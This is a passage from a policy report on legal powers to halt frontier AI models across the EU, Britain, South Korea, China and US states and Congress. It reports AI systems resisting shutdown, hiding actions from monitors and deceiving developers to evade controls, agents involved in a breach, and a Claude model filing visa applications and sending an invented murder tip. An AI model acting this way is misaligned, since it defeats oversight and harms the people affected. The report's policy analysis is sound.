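OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. Perez points out that the developer decides which risks are acceptable.

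### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023 and found weaknesses in their safeguards before release, but no statute lets ministers halt a model that fails. The institute also relies on developers for access to their models.

Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the idea in its first legislative programme but then put off a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a new AI regulator in a private member's bill, but such bills seldom pass without government support. In July 2026, Perez listed Britain among the countries with no binding AI statute.

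The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets UK ministers make temporary regulations, including bans on specified activities, if an emergency that threatens serious harm is happening or about to happen and ordinary law is too slow or too weak to deal with it. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. A wave of attacks on hospitals might qualify as an emergency, but a worrying test result probably would not. The regulations would have little effect on a model running abroad, such as in a data centre in Virginia.

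Britain has more leverage than most countries because Google DeepMind is based in London. A law could require developers that do research in Britain to let the UK's AI Security Institute test their models, and to wait for the results. Ministers would have to consider that the company might move its research to California in response.

### Seven laws out of forty

Outside the EU, powers to stop AI are rare. Perez examined forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something.

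| Law | What triggers a stop | Who can order it | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (Article 93) | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | The model's availability in the EU |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Head of any central government agency | The system or service |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A violation found by an investigation | Science minister | The violation, which may mean the service |
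| Vietnam, Law on AI | A serious incident | The responsible state agency | The system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Regulators | The service |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | Refusal to correct a violation | Regulators | The service, or new registrations |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables the labels on AI-made content | The developer, by revoking the licence | That licensee's use |

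Perez's total of seven depends on what he counts. He leaves out general remedies, such as a court order against further violations, but includes the Californian law, which does not concern dangerous capabilities. Seven is too high a count for an official worried about a frontier model, because Article 93 is the only binding provision he found that applies to general-purpose models themselves.

The EU's Act also requires AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, to have a "stop" button or something similar. But only people at the business using the system may press it, and no public authority can order them to. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

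None of the seven laws covers how to coordinate a stop across several companies or when a system may start again. The June order against Anthropic also lacked restart conditions, and officials settled the conditions for restoring Fable 5 only after it had gone offline.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has the law that sounds most like a kill switch. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

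However, the law does not require anyone to build the switch. The science minister may only recommend it to companies. A developer that ignored the recommendation could argue that it has good cause to refuse, because it has no way to comply. That excuse would be weak for a hosted model, which a developer can take offline without a special mechanism.

The trigger is also narrow. It covers an AI system that is interfering with a hospital's equipment, but probably not a model that is emptying bank accounts or one that might help somebody make a weapon next year. Since any agency head can make the request, two of them could give a company conflicting instructions.

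South Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. It lets the science minister order a company to end or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Its only mention of emergency shutdown is in a provision on funding research into how shutdown under the older law might work.

### China's powers over services

Chinese regulators can stop a service more easily. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and sending it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. If the company refuses, or the circumstances are serious, regulators may order it to suspend the service.

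The government designed these rules to control information. They could still work against a dangerous model, because a regulator could presumably treat instructions for making a pathogen as illegal content. They work less well against a model that takes actions, since an agent can break into a computer without producing any illegal content.

The 2026 measures on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, require a company that finds a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Investigators would need such records to work out what had gone wrong, but Perez found no other law that requires a company to preserve anything when it stops a service.

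For other countries, the biggest gap in China's rules concerns published weights. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that posts a model's weights for foreigners to download may fall outside them. The Chinese government has a lot of informal influence over its AI companies and could probably stop such a release. But when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, the company described the delay as its own choice.

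### What American states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report dangers to the state but don't let the state stop a model. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a safety policy and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

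These laws define incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the deception criteria, and its lawyers could have disputed each of them.

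Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company of Anthropic's size, the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the money. Neither law provides for a court order to halt a model, and SB 53 authorizes injunctions only to protect whistleblowers.

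New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a replacement closer to the California law. California's legislature had passed a different bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every copy they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Most later proposals don't address that risk.

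A state could still pass such a law. States have a general power to protect public safety and, unlike a federal agency, don't need Congress to grant it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, even though most of the farms affected were in other states. A ban on offering a dangerous model to Californians might survive on similar reasoning, though the free-speech objections to a federal ban would also apply. California has an advantage over other states because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there.

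Until then, a state attorney general who wanted to stop a model would have to sue under older laws, such as consumer protection or public nuisance law. A judge can grant an emergency order within days, but would want evidence that harm was happening or imminent, which is difficult to provide for an unreleased model.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked it to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to put a similar measure into that year's defence bill also failed.

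Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. That is hard to argue against a duty to report accidents, but would be easier against a state order that took a model offline nationwide.

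In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state rules that burden AI development. When Perez finished his survey in October, California's law was still in force and New York's was still due to take effect in January. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. Their victory makes Congress less likely to cancel the state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules.

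### When the model is built and hosted abroad

Most countries have no frontier developer. Canada, Australia, India and Switzerland don't have a binding AI statute either, and Japan's AI law gives its government no power to halt anything. Their governments can still use other laws to cut off a foreign service.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. In January 2025, the authority gave DeepSeek a similar order after the company claimed that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek had already published its models' weights, so Italians could still run their own copies.

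These cases show that a national block is practical for a hosted model. A developer can sort users by location much more easily than by nationality, though some users will disguise their location. Governments can also give orders to companies under their jurisdiction, such as internet providers, app stores and local data centres. China's 2023 measures provide for technical steps against foreign AI services that break its rules. But all these methods need a legal basis. Italy's was privacy, which wouldn't help an official worried that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

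A block protects a country only from its own residents. If Norway blocked a model that was good at hacking, someone in Brazil could still use it to attack a Norwegian hospital, and the hospital would have lost a tool for finding its security weaknesses. A recall under the EU's AI Act has the same limit, unless the developer responds by withdrawing the model everywhere. A block makes more sense when the danger is that residents will misuse the model, or that its agents are already out of control on local computers.

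Early access to a model does more to protect a country against attacks from abroad. In May the EU was still negotiating for it. OpenAI had offered the Commission access for cyber defence, but talks with Anthropic were not far enough along for a spokesperson to "speculate on potential access", according to KFGO. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, but this doesn't entitle European banks or power companies to use the model to protect themselves.

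A small country can offer a developer things it wants, such as skilled testers, a large government contract or cheap electricity for data centres, but it can't threaten the loss of 450 million potential customers, as the EU can. It can also arrange to receive another government's warnings and test results. Even with these arrangements, it is still exposed to decisions made elsewhere. In June, an order from Washington cut off America's allies from Mythos 5.

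Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and Virkkunen is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A board could pool testing, so each country wouldn't need its own experts in every kind of danger. But to stop a model everywhere, the board would need the cooperation of the government where the developer runs the model, today usually the United States or China.

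## What would a law that joins notice to power look like?

A law that joins notice to power would make developers tell the government about a dangerous model and let a named official hold the model back under published rules. Three bills in the US House of Representatives would each do part of this. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make developers report dangerous capabilities but would not let anyone stop a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let an official stop a model, but neither would make developers promptly report tests showing that an unreleased model is dangerous.

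A complete law has to specify who must report, what evidence justifies an order, who decides, what the order may require, how long it lasts, who reviews it, and how the model returns to service.

### Three bills compared

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, and the House sent it to its Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). On 23 July, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day.

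All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Lieu wants his bill passed before then, Broadband Breakfast reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The July text would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The table therefore uses the bills as introduced.

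| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Companies offering a system that took over $100 million of computing to build, if it earned them at least $500 million the year before | Developers that the Commerce Department designates |
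| What they report | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Covered incidents, within 15 days | Dangerous capabilities and incidents, within 7 days |
| What justifies an order | An imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred | No stop orders |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody |
| What an order may do | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Anything proportionate, up to a shutdown | Nothing |
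| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit | Not applicable |
| Review | A hearing first, then a court | Reconsideration by the department, or an appeals court | A hearing before any fine |
| Return to service | The order must state the conditions | No rule | Not applicable |
| Highest penalty | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | $2 million a day |

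The FRONTIER Act adds duties as developers grow. A developer is "large" if, over any three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an outside verifier with a government licence. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If somebody learned to train a dangerous model with less computing, the bill would not cover it.

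The AI Kill Switch Act has a gap for new models. It covers a company only if it earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so on a literal reading the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's big systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could fix the definition in its annual update.

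The fines are large, but much smaller than the companies' revenue. At the rate Reuters reported for the end of July, Anthropic takes in about $178 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would take about 11% of its revenue, and one of $10 million about 6%. Executives would probably worry more about the threat of prison for people who wilfully break a FRONTIER Act order.

### What evidence would be enough?

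The Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" to issue a final order under the FRONTIER Act. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do so by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

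The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself can be a long way off. A model that might help somebody make a pathogen next year would arguably qualify once its developer was about to release it. This definition helps an official who has only test results to go on, but it also makes the power much broader than the word "imminent" suggests.

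Commerce would still have struggled to meet this standard in June, because what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 fell far short of $1 billion of damage. Officials who thought the technique indicated a greater danger would have had to explain why in writing.

Anthropic's answer, that other models could do the same, might have helped it less than expected. The bill covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". But its exemption for information that people can find elsewhere doesn't count other general-purpose AI models as a source. A court would have to decide whether help that anyone can get from a rival's model is publicly available.

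*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the AI Kill Switch Act as covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the department can act only after a covered incident has occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, concealing its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.

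Several of these involve no harm, so the department could move early against a system that was out of control. But a model that would explain how to make a pathogen if asked hasn't yet done any of them.

Of the three bills, only the AI Incident Reporting Act makes a dangerous capability reportable in itself. These capabilities include help with biological weapons and attacks on important software. The bill also covers near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

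In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that wrote it, or use the information in it to regulate that developer. Agencies could still use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. If Congress passed this bill together with a stop power, officials could probably base an order on a report. But a developer would reply that stopping its model is plainly regulation. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, because a developer's lawyers will consider it when deciding how much to report.

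### Who decides, and how soon can a court step in?

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. He must first tell the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time, in which case he must explain why in writing. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. He must prove his case and show the developer everything he relied on. This requirement has no exception for classified evidence, which might discourage him from using intelligence reports.

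A final order can follow and lasts 90 days. Together, the two stages could hold a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order. That is slightly longer than the four months by which Epoch AI thinks open-weight models trail closed ones.

The weakest part of this design is how late a court gets involved. No judge could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except to decide whether the power is constitutional. If the Secretary held a model for 30 days and then lifted the order, the developer would never get an ordinary court ruling. The wait of up to 45 days is close to the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court rejected for Chicago's film censors. If courts treat the release of a model as speech, they could easily strike down this provision. Congress could fix it by letting the developer ask a judge to suspend a provisional order in the first week.

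The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem because its orders would have no end date. A developer could challenge an order directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, or ask the department within 48 hours to reconsider. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. But a developer that lost in court could stay under the order indefinitely.

Neither bill requires anyone to act on a warning. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and later died. His shirt had tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. A cabinet secretary who receives a warning has more reasons to hesitate than those riders did. Congress could require the secretary to decide whether to act within a few days of a referral and to explain the decision in writing, even if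 it is to do nothing.

The FRONTIER Act would also close off the route that Commerce took in June. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export law if they gave a different reason, such as Chinese military use, but the developer could then ask a court whether that was the real reason.

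### The developers' proposals, and testing before release

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. In its response to the June order, which Perez quotes, it asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's November proposal would let the government block a model that fails independent tests. Under OpenAI's more cautious proposal, outside evaluators could examine a model but couldn't block it.

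These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers couldn't block a model either. But if a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an order. This division of roles seems sensible because the developer hires the verifier, so a verifier with a veto would have a commercial reason not to use it. The bill also tries to keep verifiers independent through licensing and conflict-of-interest rules.

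Another approach is to make every powerful model wait for a government test. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to have the Department of Energy test their models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The American AI Security Act would similarly hold models for a review by the National Security Agency.

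Officials would then not depend on the developer to report a danger, but harmless models would be delayed too. The agency would also need enough skilled testers to keep up with developers that each release a frontier model about every seven weeks.

### Repair first, then restrict, then stop

Maldonado thinks the government should treat most faults in a released model the way security researchers treat software bugs. Her approach would work roughly like this:

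1. Officials tell the developer about the fault in confidence and in writing.
2. The developer gets a fixed period to repair it and show that the repair works.
3. If the fault is serious, the developer blocks the dangerous function or limits the model to vetted users in the meantime.
4. Officials order a full stop only if the repair fails, or if there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

She points out that the government reached the third step anyway in June, when it let about 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. She also wants a standard scale for rating jailbreaks, like the one for software flaws. With such a scale, officials and Anthropic could at least have used the same measure in their dispute.

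Maldonado does not say how long the repair period should be. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, had it tested and got the controls lifted within 18 days of the order. Two or three weeks therefore looks reasonable for a similar fault.

Attackers can use the fault while the developer repairs it. For a narrow fault in a hosted model, that risk is often acceptable, particularly if the developer watches for attempts to exploit it. It is much less acceptable if the fault gives a stranger real help with a pathogen, so in that case the restriction should come first. The approach fails for published weights, so officials worried about an open-weight model have to start with the full stop, before the developer posts the weights.

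Both stop bills allow a graduated response. A FRONTIER Act order can cover only particular users or uses, or last only until a missing safeguard is in place. The Secretary could let a model keep answering programming questions but not biology ones until a new filter passed a test. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department must consider slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to an earlier version. That last option would have been useful to the British hospitals that were using Fable 5 when it went offline.

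But neither bill requires officials to try the milder steps first. The Kill Switch Act says only that an order should be proportionate, and the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order even if the developer could fix the problem.

### Keeping the ability to stop, and to restart

An order has little effect if nobody can carry it out. Perez proposes requiring everyone who could halt an AI agent to maintain the means of doing so. For a typical agent, that would probably include the developer, the cloud company that runs the model and the business that deployed the agent. He would also let the government give emergency orders to infrastructure providers, and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need.

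The AI Kill Switch Act would cover some of this by requiring companies to keep the ability to cut off a single user or shut down a whole system. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting another developer's model would probably be covered too. Smaller businesses that run agents would not be, although they may be the only ones who know what their agents have started.

The FRONTIER Act imposes no such duty, but its orders bind anyone who knows about them and helps the developer evade them. The orders also cover modified copies of a stopped model and later models trained largely on its answers. The rule on later models might deter an American company from copying a stopped model, but officials would struggle to enforce it against a Chinese company.

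Perez also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including backups that don't depend on AI. A hospital that uses an AI agent to manage its beds would need a manual procedure and staff who remember how to use it.

A law also has to specify what a company must preserve after a stop and when it may resume. Existing laws mostly neglect both questions. Of the two bills, the FRONTIER Act has the stronger rules on resuming. It requires every order to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift all or part of the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has gone, and must answer an application within 14 days. The Kill Switch Act has no restart rule, but it requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order, and let officials verify that it has obeyed.

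A good law would need both notice and power, and it would also need to name a body to test the repair, which neither bill does. Without such a body, the Secretary who stopped the model would also judge whether it was safe again, perhaps using the developer's own figures.

### Who else needs to know?

A stop order deals only with the developer. Somebody also has to warn hospitals, look for attackers and talk to allies, and the three bills barely address this work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the only official the Secretary of Commerce must consult is an under secretary for AI security, whom he appoints. The Kill Switch Act works through the director of CISA, which is already short of staff, and requires consultation with Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets Commerce share reports with other agencies but doesn't require it to. None of the bills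 gives the health department a role, even for a warning about a pathogen.

The United States has a clearer arrangement for major cyber incidents. A 2016 directive from President Obama made the FBI responsible for pursuing the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security for helping victims and warning others at risk, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for combining what the spy agencies know. In a serious case, the agencies form a temporary group to coordinate their work, but joining it gives an agency no new legal powers. They formed one in December 2020, after Russian hackers had entered federal networks through software made by SolarWinds.

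A similar plan for dangerous models might make Commerce the lead agency, because CAISI is already part of it and has agreements with the main developers. CAISI would repeat the developer's most important tests and say how confident it was in the results. Intelligence agencies would find out whether any hostile group was looking for the kind of help the model could give, and how close foreign models were to being able to provide it. The health department would decide what to tell laboratories, hospitals and DNA synthesis companies about a biological danger, and CISA would warn power grid operators and banks about a hacking danger.

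Allies should also get early notice. Britain's AI Security Institute could check the test results, and an American order might cut off defenders in London or Ottawa, as the June order did.

A company that hackers have attacked usually wants the government's help, but a developer that reports its own model risks an order against it, and so has a reason to say as little as possible. That makes CAISI's independent tests more important than the equivalent work after a hack. Their importance is also a reason to protect CAISI from the Secretary it works for, who may want its results to support a decision he has already made. The FRONTIER Act gives some protection by requiring him to send Congress any technical assessment within three days of issuing an order. However, he has to prepare one only for a final order, and only if Commerce has already published its testing methods.

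Congress may also investigate incidents itself. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a planned rapid-response body. It would draw on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what went wrong in an incident. The caucus could help Congress understand a crisis, but it couldn't direct the agencies responding to it.

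### A biological warning 20 days before release

Suppose a very large developer concludes that its new model can help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It plans to release the model in 20 days with a filter it considers adequate. The AI Kill Switch Act would do nothing here, because no incident has occurred and the model isn't on sale. The table shows what the other two bills would do, assuming that Commerce has written the necessary rules and that the developer's verifier sees the results promptly and is alarmed by them.

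| Day | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reaches its conclusion and has 7 days to report it | The developer owes no 72-hour report, because a capability isn't an incident |
| 3 | Commerce may still know nothing | The verifier decides that the risk is imminent |
| 6 | Commerce may still know nothing | The verifier must have told the Secretary by now |
| 7 | The report must reach Commerce | The Secretary offers the developer a chance to fix the problem |
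| 9 | Commerce must have told congressional leaders, if it thinks the risk is imminent | The developer argues that its filter is enough |
| 10 | Commerce may share the report with health and intelligence agencies | The Secretary issues a provisional order |
| 20 | The developer releases the model | The model stays unreleased, and the time to request a hearing runs out |
| 50 | No further step | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided, if the developer asked for one by day 20 |
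| 55 | No further step | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, officials would get at least 13 days' warning before a release but no power to stop or delay it. They could alert laboratories and ask the developer to wait. If Commerce decided that the risk was neither imminent nor ongoing, it would have no deadline for telling Congress about this first report, because the bill's 30-day deadline covers only later reports that add new information. The seven-day deadline is also slow, since it could use up a third of the available time.

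The FRONTIER Act does better in the table only because of the assumption about the verifier. If the verifier thought the filter was good enough, it would have nothing to refer. Smaller developers don't need a verifier, but they would have to publish their risk assessment by the day of the release, so Commerce might learn about the danger on day 20 along with everyone else. Large developers must also send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, but normally only every three months.

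The verifiers would also not exist for some time. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The emergency power has no such delay, so for perhaps a year and a half the Secretary could stop a model but would have no reliable way to learn that he should. Even if the whole system worked, the bill would not require him to tell the health department about a dangerous model.

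Passing both bills would close most of these gaps. It would be simpler to add dangerous capabilities to the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule and apply the rule to every frontier developer, with a copy of each report going to the agency that deals with that kind of danger. Congress could also make a report automatically delay the model's release. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the government and then wait 30 days, which gives officials time to investigate and, if necessary, go to court.

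If the developer in the example reported on day 3 and then had to wait 30 days, it could release the model on day 33 instead of day 20. Commerce could end the wait early if CAISI found that the filter worked. An official who wanted more than 30 days would have to issue an order and defend it.

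## What are the dangers of giving governments the power to stop a model?

A government with the power to stop models could stop a harmless one by mistake or to punish the company that made it. Critics have named several other dangers, some of which have already appeared in a milder form. Most of these dangers would remain even if no law granted the power, because American officials held models back in 2026 without a law written for that purpose.

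### Punishing one company or favouring another

A stop order can cost a developer far more than a fine, so officials may be tempted to use it against a company they dislike. Judge Lin found that the administration had already misused other powers this way in the Pentagon dispute. Axios pointed out that by 12 June the government had listed Anthropic as too dangerous for the Pentagon, while another department had placed it under controls as too dangerous for foreigners. Rozenshtein wrote three days later that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

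It is less clear that a grudge lay behind the June order. Mint's editorial *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later allayed that fear. This is only partly convincing, because OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. However, the reason for the difference might be that Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not.

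A government could use this power to favour a company, though so far this is only a fear. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which his family has invested. Favouritism would be harder to challenge in court than a punishment, because the favoured company never receives an order that anyone could contest. The usual proposed remedy is a published standard that applies to every developer, so that a judge can compare how officials treated two similar models.

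### Political conditions on a release

An official who controls a release could privately ask the developer to change what the model says about politics. Conner finds this easy to imagine, given the administration's order against "woke AI", but he cites no case of it.

Officials have also used consumer protection law to put pressure on political content. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed that steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" could count as deceiving consumers, according to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*. A developer could protect itself by telling users about the steering. But the warning would have to make clear that the system doesn't try to give the best possible answer, according to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*. Few companies would want to say that about their product.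 The digital rights group EFF objected that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

The proposal doesn't mention permission to release a model, and the FTC says companies could still stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force on AI, so he has a say in both matters. The danger exists under either party. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that any future administration could punish a model for being "too woke" or for spreading misinformation.

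Congress could limit stop orders to listed dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and cancel any condition that officials leave out of the written order. This would do little about conditions that officials only hint at over the phone, unless the developer was willing to report them.

### Keeping the capability for the government

In April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, bringing the total to about 120. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House opposed the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*). Officials cited security, but one unnamed person said some also worried that serving the added organisations would use computing power and might hamper the government's own use of the model (Hindustan Times, *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access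 to Mythos Model*). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, 2026, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*).

This is the best evidence that officials put their own access first, but it is fairly thin. The security worry was real, because unauthorised users in an online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic also gave about 150 more organisations access in early June, after working with the government. By 23 June, parts of the National Security Agency had themselves lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

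A long stop raises a bigger fear. The editorial in Mint argues that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access to them would gain great power. Conner gives the example of an administration that, before an election, secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" but not the Democratic National Committee.

An expiry date and a public list of who has access would each limit this danger. The AI Kill Switch Act has neither. It also doesn't specify whether agencies may keep using a model they have stopped for everyone else.

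### Stopping a safe model on weak evidence

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the Fable 5 jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, thought the information the model revealed was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The public could not judge who was right because nobody had published Amazon's report.

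Alarming results can also be exaggerated as people repeat them. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official later said, in AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

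Even the milder account is worrying, and an official who heard it might reasonably want to act before checking every detail. The safeguard is a technical review within days, by people who don't work for the official who wants the order. The reviewers should also test other models, to see whether they can do the same things. The security experts who asked the government to reverse the June order wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

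### Will developers report less?

Maldonado predicts that developers will become less open about vulnerabilities if being open forces them to withdraw their models. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can report it and risk a stop order, or hide it and risk being found out. Each stop order makes reporting less attractive, unless the penalty for hiding a danger also rises.

So far the largest developers have kept disclosing problems with their models. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra two months after the June order. Anthropic began searching old test transcripts for incidents in July and later widened the search to less serious cases, according to a company post quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Besides the visa applications, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent an invented tip about a murder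 to a website in Philadelphia. The company found the tip on 28 September but didn't tell the police until 7 October.

This is weak evidence against Maldonado's prediction, because nobody can count the reports that companies decide not to make. In the visa and murder cases, an outsider's website had received the model's submission, so the developer could not be sure of keeping the incident secret. A jailbreak that only the developer's staff know about is much easier to hide. The June order may also have made developers warier of outside testers, since Amazon's researchers found the fault that led to the order.

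The task force has made the incentive worse. Emil Michael, who threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, is also building the system that companies are supposed to use to warn of jailbreaks early, according to Stan.

American aviation separates these roles. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports promptly generally avoids a penalty for an unintentional violation. There are too few frontier developers for anonymity to work, but protection from fines could. The AI Kill Switch Act offers a little of that protection by making officials consider, when they set a fine, whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. A developer whose main worry is losing its product would also need some confidence that officials will usually let it fix the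 fault before they stop the model.

### Customers and allies look elsewhere

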